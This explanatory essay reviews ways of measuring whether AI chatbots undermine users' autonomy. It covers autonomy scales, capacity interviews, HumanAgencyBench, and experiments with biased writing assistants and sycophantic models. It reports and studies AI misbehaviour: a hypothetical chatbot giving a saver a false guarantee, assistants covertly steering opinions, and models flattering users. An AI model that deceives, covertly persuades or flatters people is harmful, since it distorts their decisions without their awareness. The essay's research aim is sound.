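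A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. The easiest way to establish this is to compare its results with a criterion, an independent and trusted way of telling who has the property. The makers of a pregnancy test, for example, can check its results against later scans. A similar check for autonomy would need some decisions that everybody accepts as autonomous and others that everybody accepts as not. Brainwashing would supply some clear cases, but philosophers disagree about the cases that matter most here, such as decisions influenced by true but alarming wording.

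Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that when there is no independent criterion to check a test against, researchers should use theory to predict what the property will correlate with, and then check whether the scores follow that pattern. For instance, autonomous people should report feeling less pressured. But people who like to describe themselves favourably would also report this, so the prediction can come true even if the scale measures the wrong thing.

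### Questionnaires about autonomy in general

The most developed questionnaires come from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan founded. In this theory, people act autonomously when they feel that they endorse what they are doing and that it fits their values. They can rely on others and still act autonomously, as long as they do so willingly.

*The index of autonomous functioning* (Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan, 2012) presents a 15-item scale based on this definition. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("completely true"). Five items concern authorship, such as "My decisions represent my most important values and feelings". Five concern interest in one's own reactions, and five concern susceptibility to control, such as doing things to avoid feeling ashamed. The total is the sum of the authorship and interest averages minus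 the control average, so it can range from −3 to 9. Most samples averaged about 5.

Weinstein and colleagues gave 198 statements to 1,432 people online. They dropped 90 because the answers were too lopsided or varied too little, had five experts judge the rest, and then kept only those that formed three distinct clusters based on how people tended to answer them. The 90 included "I am biased by the beliefs of others". Dropping it was statistically sound, since a statement that most people answer alike does little to tell them apart, but it removed one of the few statements that bear directly on the brother's complaint.

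The researchers then checked the scores mostly against other questionnaires. In two student samples, the index correlated at 0.64 and 0.67 with a scale of how far people felt their need for autonomy was satisfied (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). It also correlated at 0.33 with a measure of people's tendency to give flattering answers about themselves. The index still predicted outcomes such as self-acceptance after the researchers adjusted for this tendency, so the tendency doesn't fully explain those links. The researchers also ran a laboratory study of how pairs of people got on, and diary studies in which people with higher scores reported more vitality and less stress from day to day.

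Scores on the index were very stable over six months in a sample of 160 students, 156 of whom completed the final round. This is fairly good evidence that the index measures a lasting trait, but that stability makes it a poor test of a single decision. The saver would score about the same the day before she talked to the chatbot and the day after, whatever it told her.

The index is also close to Frankfurt's theory, since one item has people rate whether their "whole self" stands behind their important decisions. It therefore shares the theory's weakness. After two years of flattery from a chatbot, the saver would stand behind her decisions wholeheartedly and score high.

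Need-satisfaction scales cover shorter periods. Weinstein and colleagues used a 21-item version and, for the daily diaries, a nine-item version. In the longer version, people rate the past month from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I am free to decide for myself how to live my life". Both versions also cover competence and relatedness, which is the feeling of belonging and being cared for. AI research has only partly adopted these scales. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, adapted the relatedness items from a newer version. Those items suit a study of companionship but don't measure whether users felt free.

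### Scales written for AI use

Several groups published scales in 2025 and 2026 that mention AI or automation directly, some of them very short. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of writing with personalised AI, people rated three statements from 1 to 7, including "I had full control over the writing content". The ratings were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.819. Alpha usually runs from 0 to 1 and rises when people who agree with one item also agree with the others. The paper's title says that personalised AI undermines autonomy, but these items measure people's sense of autonomy, which can be mistaken even when their answers are consistent.

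In *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, Lu, Chen and Wei (2026) define cognitive autonomy as the capacity to evaluate information, form judgements and regulate one's own thinking when outside help is available. Their scale has nine items, written in Chinese, which cover knowing what AI is good for, checking its output and adjusting how much one relies on it. After a review by four experts, the researchers cut three of the original 12 items, including "I will control myself when using AI", which was ambiguous.

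Scores on the scale correlated at 0.70 with a questionnaire on general metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). In a third study, people with higher scores also said they stayed mentally engaged while using AI. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this last finding is self-reported. They did not give participants a wrong answer from an AI system to see whether they caught it, which would have been a more convincing test of a scale about checking AI output.

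Another problem is that many participants chose the same option for all nine items. In the first sample, 79 of 210 students did this, as did 145 of 400 participants in the second. Lu and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, reasoning that identical answers don't prove inattention. That's fair, because a person may agree equally with nine similar statements. But identical answers raise alpha, which was 0.933 in the first sample. When Lu and colleagues removed those 79 students, one statistical check suggested that the scale measured two things instead of one, though the two groups of items made little theoretical sense.

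Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, separate perceived loss of autonomy from perceived loss of control, which earlier researchers had treated as one feeling. In their surveys, loss of autonomy mattered more when people considered automated shopping, and loss of control mattered more for automated driving. This suggests that a researcher studying the saver should not treat "I felt in control" as a substitute for "the choice was mine".

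*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a scale that measures whether users feel that an AI system fits their values. Its developers tested the scale's structure on a new sample of 259 people, and they state that it measures perception, because users can't see a system's internal objectives. This makes the score ambiguous as evidence about autonomy. The saver's score would rise whether the chatbot learned to respect her caution or talked her out of it.

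Other scales are narrower or still being planned. *GenAI Literacy and GenAI-Assisted Self-Regulated Learning Behaviors* reports an alpha of 0.942 for a 34-item scale of students' learning agency. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, plans to adapt general autonomy scales for older people and ask, for example, whether users feel they can direct the conversation.

### Regret

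The Decision Regret Scale concerns one particular decision, which suits the saver's case better. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues wrote it for patients looking back on medical choices (*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, 2003). People rate five statements, such as "The choice did me a lot of harm" (in the PhenX Toolkit's version), from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". After reversing the two negatively worded items, a researcher subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25 and takes the average. A score of 0 means no regret, and 100 means the most regret possible.

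Brehaut and colleagues gave the scale to four groups of patients. People with more regret were less satisfied with their decisions (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and had felt more conflicted about them (0.31 to 0.52). Regret was also somewhat higher among people with a lower quality of life. Groups of patients who felt differently about their decisions had different regret scores, so the scale seems to measure regret.

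Regret differs from lost autonomy, though. Once the fund has fallen, the saver might give the second most regretful answer to every item and score 75, whether the chatbot had given her a fair account or a false guarantee. Users also sometimes express regret in their conversations with chatbots, and that regret isn't enough to show lost autonomy either.

### Tests of decision-making capacity

Doctors sometimes need to know whether a patient is able to consent to treatment, and they have a test for it that doesn't rely on how the patient feels. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment is an interview of 15 to 20 minutes about a treatment the patient has been offered. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* lists its four parts:

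- Understanding (0–6 points): can she explain the condition, the treatment, and its benefits and risks?
- Appreciation (0–4): does she accept that this information applies to her?
- Reasoning (0–8): can she compare the options, foresee consequences for her daily life, and reach a choice that follows from her own explanation?
- Expressing a choice (0–2): can she state clearly what she wants?

The interviewer gives each answer 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is insufficient. There is no overall score or pass mark, so a clinician still has to decide whether the patient is competent.

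Trained interviewers agree closely about the scores. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, found agreement of 0.93 to 1 on individual items when they tested 39 psychiatric inpatients. Unaided clinicians agree much less. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, had five doctors from different specialties interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia, and the doctors' ratings varied widely.

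However, raters can agree with one another even if the tool isn't valid. Earlier researchers had checked the tool against an expert panel's verdicts, which are a reasonable standard but still opinions. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* notes that no gold-standard assessment of capacity exists and all the main tools rely partly on a clinician's subjective view.

The MacArthur tool also leaves out pressure from other people. *Coercion, competence, and consent in offenders with personality disorder* used a separate questionnaire to measure whether people felt coerced. Professionals who assess capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, have noticed a similar gap. A clinical psychologist quoted in *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* suspects that many adults pass the legal test, including for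 managing money, while "they're still being ripped off". Another thinks assessors overlook undue influence because it isn't on the list they have memorised.

Some tools do cover undue influence, the legal term for exploiting a position of trust or power to steer another person's decision. Quinn and colleagues wrote a checklist for adult protection workers in California, with boxes for the client's vulnerability, the influencer's power, the tactics used and any unfair outcome. The checklist fits the brother's complaint much better because it covers what the influencer did. But according to *Susceptibility to Undue Influence*, a review for medical experts in inheritance disputes, no study had tested the validity or reliability of this or any other formal tool for undue influence.

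The Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale is the existing instrument closest to what the brother needs. *The WALLET Study* explains that an interviewer asks an older person about a real financial decision. The interview covers the same four abilities as the MacArthur tool, as well as the person's financial situation, psychological vulnerability, and susceptibility to undue influence and exploitation.

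So far, the evidence for the scale mostly concerns cognitive ability. Flores and Lichtenberg (2022), in *Cross-Validation of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale*, gave it to 95 older adults and found that total scores were related to executive functioning (skills such as planning and switching attention). Campbell and Lichtenberg (2019), in *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults*, tested a short version on 73 cognitively healthy people and 45 with impairments. The impaired group was more likely to score above the cut-off for high risk. These findings are useful for deciding whom to protect, but they don't establish that the scale can tell a manipulated decision from a fair one when the person is as capable as the saver.

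### How a manipulated person can pass

Suppose a researcher visits the saver the morning after she moved her money and adapts these instruments to her decision. Her scores might be as follows, depending on whether the chatbot had given her the false guarantee or a fair account of the risks:

| Measure | After the false guarantee | After the fair account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I had full control" (1–7) | 7 | 7 |
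| Decision regret (0–100) | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding (0–6) | 6 | 6 |
| Appreciation (0–4) | 4, or less if the interviewer knows there is no guarantee | 4 |
| Reasoning (0–8) | 8 | 8 |
| Expressing a choice (0–2) | 2 | 2 |

She earns full marks for understanding because she can restate in her own words the interviewer's explanation that share funds can lose half their value. Her reasoning is also good, since moving the money would be sensible if the guarantee were real.

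Appreciation is the only part of the test that might reveal the lie. When the interviewer asks whether the risk applies to her, she says no, because her fund has a guarantee. An interviewer who knows the product would notice the error at once, but one who doesn't might accept her answer, since she gives a clear reason and shows no sign of illness. The test can therefore help to uncover a false belief only if somebody has already checked the facts. It would find nothing in the case of the alarming wording, where everything the chatbot told her was true.

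A better validation study would randomly assign people to honest or deceptive versions of a conversation and test whether the groups' scores on a scale differed. The validations of the autonomy index, the regret scale and Lu and colleagues' scale did not include such a comparison. Ratings of felt choice would probably differ little between the groups, because people often fail to notice what has influenced them.

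### Timing the sense of agency

Some psychologists measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action, through errors in perceived time rather than questionnaires. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras introduced the best-known method in *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002). Participants watched a fast-moving clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded a quarter of a second later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone.

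When a key press produced a tone, people judged the press to happen about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either occurred alone. This perceived shift of an action and its effect towards each other is known as intentional binding. When the researchers used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make participants' fingers twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed to move apart instead.

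Social pressure also affects binding. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues had volunteers play a game in which they could give another person a mild electric shock for a small payment. In some trials the volunteers chose freely whether to do so, and in others an experimenter told them what to do. The volunteers judged the gap between key press and tone to be longer when following orders.

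This method is hard to apply to the saver's decision. She tapped "confirm" of her own accord, and the screen changed a moment later, so she would probably show normal binding whatever the chatbot had told her. The method concerns the link between a movement and its immediate result, but the brother's complaint is about the beliefs and values that led to the movement. There is also some doubt about what binding measures. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found a similar effect when people watched a virtual hand press a button, which suggests that seeing a cause and its effect may be enough to produce it.

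### What people do afterwards

Researchers could also observe what the saver does with her decision and ignore what she says about it. Three kinds of behaviour look promising.

People might reverse a manipulated decision once they have had time to think. The bank could hold the transfer for 14 days and then ask the saver to confirm it. If 30% of savers cancelled after manipulative conversations and only 10% after honest ones, that would be good evidence that the manipulative conversations led to less considered decisions. But a delay helps only if something changes during it. The saver will still believe in the guarantee after two weeks unless somebody corrects her. She might also cancel for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a bad week for share prices or an unexpected bill.

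Another possible test is whether a person makes the same choice when the options are worded differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the first response as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same response as letting 400 people die, 22% did. A person whose choice changes with the wording hasn't based it on the facts alone, so researchers could describe the two funds to the saver in several equivalent ways and check whether the saver's choice changes.

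This test would catch some effects of the alarming wording. It would give the wrong result for the false guarantee, because the lie would make her more consistent: someone who believes she can't lose will choose the share fund however the researcher describes it. Inconsistency is also common among people nobody has manipulated, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants show.

The most informative behaviour is probably her response to new reasons. A researcher could tell her that the guarantee doesn't exist and offer to move the money back free of charge. If she accepts at once, the guarantee was probably keeping her in the fund, and it may well be why she bought it. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the chatbot's honest arguments may have been enough for her, she may have found new reasons since, or she may not want to admit that she was fooled. The two-year saver's case is harder still,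 because the chatbot told her nothing false, so there is no single claim to correct. A researcher could offer her new arguments for caution, but her changed attitude to risk would affect how much weight she gave them.

### Rating the AI system instead of the person

All of these methods need access to the person. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating how AI models behave towards users. The researchers define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They score models on six behaviours they expect to support it: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries.

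The benchmark uses simulated users. For each behaviour, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 test messages and rated their quality, and the researchers selected 500 varied ones. In the tests about important decisions, for example, a simulated user asks the model being tested to make a major life choice for them, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason such as stress. Another model, o3, grades each reply by starting from 10 points and subtracting points for each fault on a fixed list. In the learning tests, a model loses 7 points for giving away an answer that the user wanted to work out.

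Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models. The most recent were GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which are no longer the newest available. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's averaged 17.8%. A typical reply in the tests of deferring decisions expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

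The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3 agreed with the average human rating at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. So o3 predicts the group's average rating better than a typical member of the group does. But the low agreement among people means they don't share much of a standard for o3 to match.

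Scores on the value manipulation tests depend heavily on how manipulation is defined. The simulated user has an unusual value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and must choose between satisfying it and getting something conventional, such as more money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid setting off the models' safety filters. A model scores well if it goes along with the unusual value and badly if it steers the user towards the money. But a model that honestly points out how much the palindrome will cost is using what El-Sayed and colleagues would call rational persuasion, so some of the replies that lose points for manipulation may be fair advice.

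Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. They recommend randomised trials to find out how these behaviours affect people. Each test is a single message and reply, so the benchmark can't capture two years of encouragement. It is good at detecting changes in how companies build their products. Claude 3.5 models, for instance, scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. For the brother, a low score for the chatbot his sister used would be a reason to read the transcript carefully, but not evidence about her decision, because she might have ignored the bad advice or been unlucky with a model that usually behaves well.

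*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes measuring the agency of whole institutions by tracking which groups have enough power to settle a decision, how small the smallest such groups are, and how many of their members are human. These measures could show that AI systems were displacing people on a bank's investment committee, but not whether any one member's vote was really their own.

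## Whether people notice that an AI has influenced them

A researcher could ask the saver whether the chatbot changed her decision, and most of the questionnaires described so far assume that people can answer such questions accurately. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, and several research groups have recently run similar tests on people who write or talk with AI systems.

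### Explaining one's own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

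Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements. People instead work out a plausible cause, much as they would for a stranger. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the experiment guessed reasons very similar to those the participants gave. So if the saver says she bought shares because she won't need the money for thirty years, she may be right. But because that is a good reason to buy shares, she might well give it even if something else had influenced her.

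In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. Many who missed a swap explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only that face had.

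People often fail to notice when the option they chose is swapped for another, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 supermarket shoppers to taste jams and smell teas, then secretly swapped the ones they preferred for the alternatives. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, found a similar result with political opinions, which are less trivial than choices of jam or tea. The researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' survey answers, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, participants' opinions were still closer to the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to argue for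 those answers.

That last finding matters for anyone who questions the saver. If she spends an hour defending her purchase to her brother, she may believe in it more firmly afterward, and her explanation may come more from that argument than from her conversation with the chatbot.

### When people do know their reasons

Critics have argued that Nisbett and Wilson asked people for something they could not have known. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that participants in many of these experiments saw only one version of the materials, so they had nothing to compare it with. The researchers could tell that a detail had made a difference because they compared groups. The same objection applies to the saver. She can report what she thought during the conversation, but she can't compare that evening with one in which the conversation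 didn't happen.

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks suggest that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept switching to the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then affect the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and shoppers who denied choosing a pair because it was on the right would be telling the truth. Newell and Shanks say that to test awareness fairly, researchers should ask people about whatever actually drove the decision, and ask soon enough that they still remember it.

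Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made a related argument about timing and wording in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). People who think aloud while solving a problem can report quite accurately what they are attending to at that moment. They are much less accurate when asked later why they did something, because they then have to infer a cause. Careful questioning can also help people remember. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices.

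An investigator studying whether a chatbot influenced a saver's choice between two funds should talk to her the next morning rather than a year later, and should ask what she noticed and believed at each point before asking what caused her decision. Even a very good interview might not reveal an influence she never paid attention to, such as the order in which the chatbot mentioned the funds.

### Writing with a biased assistant

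Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For half of this group, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. They did not tell the participants about these instructions.

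In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. Yet only 10% of the users who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said that its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Only 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second thought that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

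The experiment shows that the assistant influenced the group and that few members reported any influence, but it can't show which of the denials were false. A rise from 35% to 45% doesn't require most people to have changed their answer. Some of the users who denied being influenced, perhaps many, may have answered the survey just as they would have without the assistant.

Surveys like this one also tend to treat three questions as one: whether a person's view changed, whether the AI changed it, and whether the influence was fair. People can be right about one and wrong about another, so each question needs separate evidence.

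| Question | What Jakesch and colleagues asked users | What evidence would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did my view change? | What they had thought before taking part | An answer recorded beforehand |
| Did the AI change it? | Whether the assistant "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument | A comparison with similar people who did not use the AI |
| Was the influence fair? | Whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" | The suggestions themselves, and a standard for judging them |

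People find it hard to tell from memory whether their opinions have changed. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman changed high-school students' opinions about school busing through a group discussion, then asked them to recall what they had said at the start. The students remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. Jakesch and colleagues found some of the same distortion. They asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position in advance. The assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). People who compare their present view with their memory of the old one would therefore tend to underestimate how far they had moved.

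*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) largely solved this problem with two experiments on a total of 2,582 participants. The researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the second experiment, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). The 1,097 participants in that experiment then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side, while the control group didn't move.

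In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who used a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested text. This suggests that people can be influenced by suggestions they reject, though the comparison is weaker than the main one because this group chose to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

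Most participants disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This description mainly concerns fairness, though it is often taken as a sign that people were unaware of the influence. Someone might notice that every suggestion favours one side and still find each of them reasonable. In one example, the assistant completed a sentence with the claim that the death penalty "violates the Eighth Amendment". Many American lawyers believe this, but the Supreme Court has upheld the death penalty since 1976, so the suggestion presents a contested claim as settled.

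Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations". The best evidence for that description comes from a third group in the first experiment, who read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing unaided. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who wrote with the assistant, so something about writing with it added to the effect of the arguments. People may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, adjusted their opinions to match it, or found the assistant's side easier to bring to mind. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart. Another possible explanation, and a much less worrying one, is that people paid more attention to arguments that arrived while they were writing.

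### Feeling in control

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what happens while people write. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed each of them immediately afterwards while replaying the session. They paused the replay whenever a suggestion appeared and asked what the person had been thinking. This follows the critics' advice fairly well, since they asked soon after the writing and about particular moments.

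The participants described reading each suggestion and checking whether they agreed with it, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. One said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Two began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Others wrote against suggestions they disliked, so the suggestions still determined their topic.

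Almost all the participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One denied that the assistant had influenced the text, saying "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another saw from the replay that the essay had drifted from a neutral starting point, but was content with that because they had always been free to undo it. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but wrote mostly criticisms, and said that the suggestions "weren't wrong".

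These people were right that they controlled which suggestions to accept, but they did not control which ones the assistant offered. In the terms used earlier, they kept their agency, but it is an open question whether they kept their autonomy. The third writer might say that the assistant had reminded them of some real problems, as a good editor does, but a good editor would also have mentioned the benefits.

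Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, including 462 by people who wrote unaided. The more often the assistant suggested a topic, the more of the finished essay that topic tended to take up. On average, people with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those without one, and suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. These figures support what the interviewees said about their attention. The interviews are weaker evidence of influence, because asking someone "What did this suggestion make you think?" assumes that it made them think something.

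People may also approve of an AI's text even when they dislike what it does to their opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 adults in the UK write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or just a rating of agreement, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers made changes in only 23% of cases. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

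About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions. They thought the AI versions came from people who were more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more extreme (by 4.5 points) and better educated. The writers had said they would welcome clearer prose, but most did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme.

Röttger and colleagues describe this as a tension between what people say they want and what they do. That may be partly right, but the researchers measured distortion by comparing the AI version with the writer's own paragraph, which can also misrepresent her. Someone with strong views who writes timidly will look more extreme when an AI writes for her, and she may be right that the AI version is closer to what she thinks. Her approval is better evidence that she is satisfied with the text than that readers will understand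 her correctly.

### Why warnings often fail

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the failure of the advance warning had surprised the team, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

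Wilson and Nancy Brekke suggest one explanation in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994). To correct for an unwanted influence, people have to know that it exists, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their thinking to adjust. A warning about bias meets only some of these conditions. A participant who learns that the assistant was against fracking still doesn't know whether her opinion moved by half a point or not at all.

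A more favourable interpretation is that people who heard about the bias and kept their new opinions passed Christman's test for alienation, because they had come across some good arguments and saw no reason to give them up. To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers would have to show participants their earlier and later answers side by side, explain how the group had shifted, and ask which answer they now stood by. If most stood by the new one, it would be much harder to call the change a loss of autonomy.

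Röttger and colleagues tested warnings in a separate study with 669 writers. Some writers had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, once before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. They edited no more often than writers who saw no notice, and were no less likely to prefer the AI version. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference. But the notice described a general tendency, so a writer could believe it and still think the paragraph in front of her was fine.

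In at least one experiment, perceived bias made an AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a trial in which 2,144 people in the United States talked with ChatGPT about economic policies on which they disagreed with most economists. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversations, they told half of the participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political party. They also showed some of these participants a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

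People in this trial who perceived a political bias in the AI were harder to persuade. A warning that the assistant is biased against their side gives people a much stronger reason to resist than a general notice does. But the AI was making truthful arguments for a view that most experts hold, so the warning may have led people to reject good reasons. A regulator who tested warnings only by how much they reduced persuasion would count that as a success. A better test would be whether the warning made people resist false claims more than true ones.

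### Flattery that seems objective

People may be especially slow to question an AI that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. The 11 models studied endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

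Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how people are affected when a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel. In the most realistic, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half had a chatbot that took their side, and half had one that criticised what they had done. Afterwards, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than the others on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply.

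Participants rated the agreeable replies as higher in quality and said they would be more likely to use that chatbot again. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only echoed their own view. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. A user's confidence that her adviser was impartial is therefore not reassuring evidence, and the thumbs-up ratings that users give to real chats have the same problem.

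In that experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Labels that tell users they are talking to a machine may therefore lower users' trust in the advice without reducing its influence.

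These experiments establish less about fairness than the word "sycophantic" implies. They compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The groups could therefore differ because flattery made people more certain, because criticism made them less certain, or both. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict is some reason to think the critical reply was better. In the real quarrels, the researchers had only one side of the story, and some participants who felt more in the right after a friendly chat may have been in the right.

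### Blaming an AI that made no difference

Most of this research concerns influence that people miss, but people also report influence that did not occur. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students watched a film while someone ran a power saw outside the room. Many of the students said afterwards that the noise had lowered their ratings, but their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet. They assumed the noise had affected their ratings because they would expect a power saw to spoil a film.

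It is now similarly plausible to blame a chatbot. Once the share fund has fallen, the saver has good reasons to do so. Believing she was misled is more comfortable than believing she was rash, her brother has already suggested that explanation, and news stories about manipulative AI make it easier to believe. She could sincerely say that she would never have bought the fund on her own and still be wrong, because she had already decided to buy it before she opened the chat.

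The brother may also be wrong about his sister. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), the sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued that people tend to think persuasive messages affect others more than themselves. The brother may well believe that the same transcript would not have moved him, but that belief gives him no information about her.

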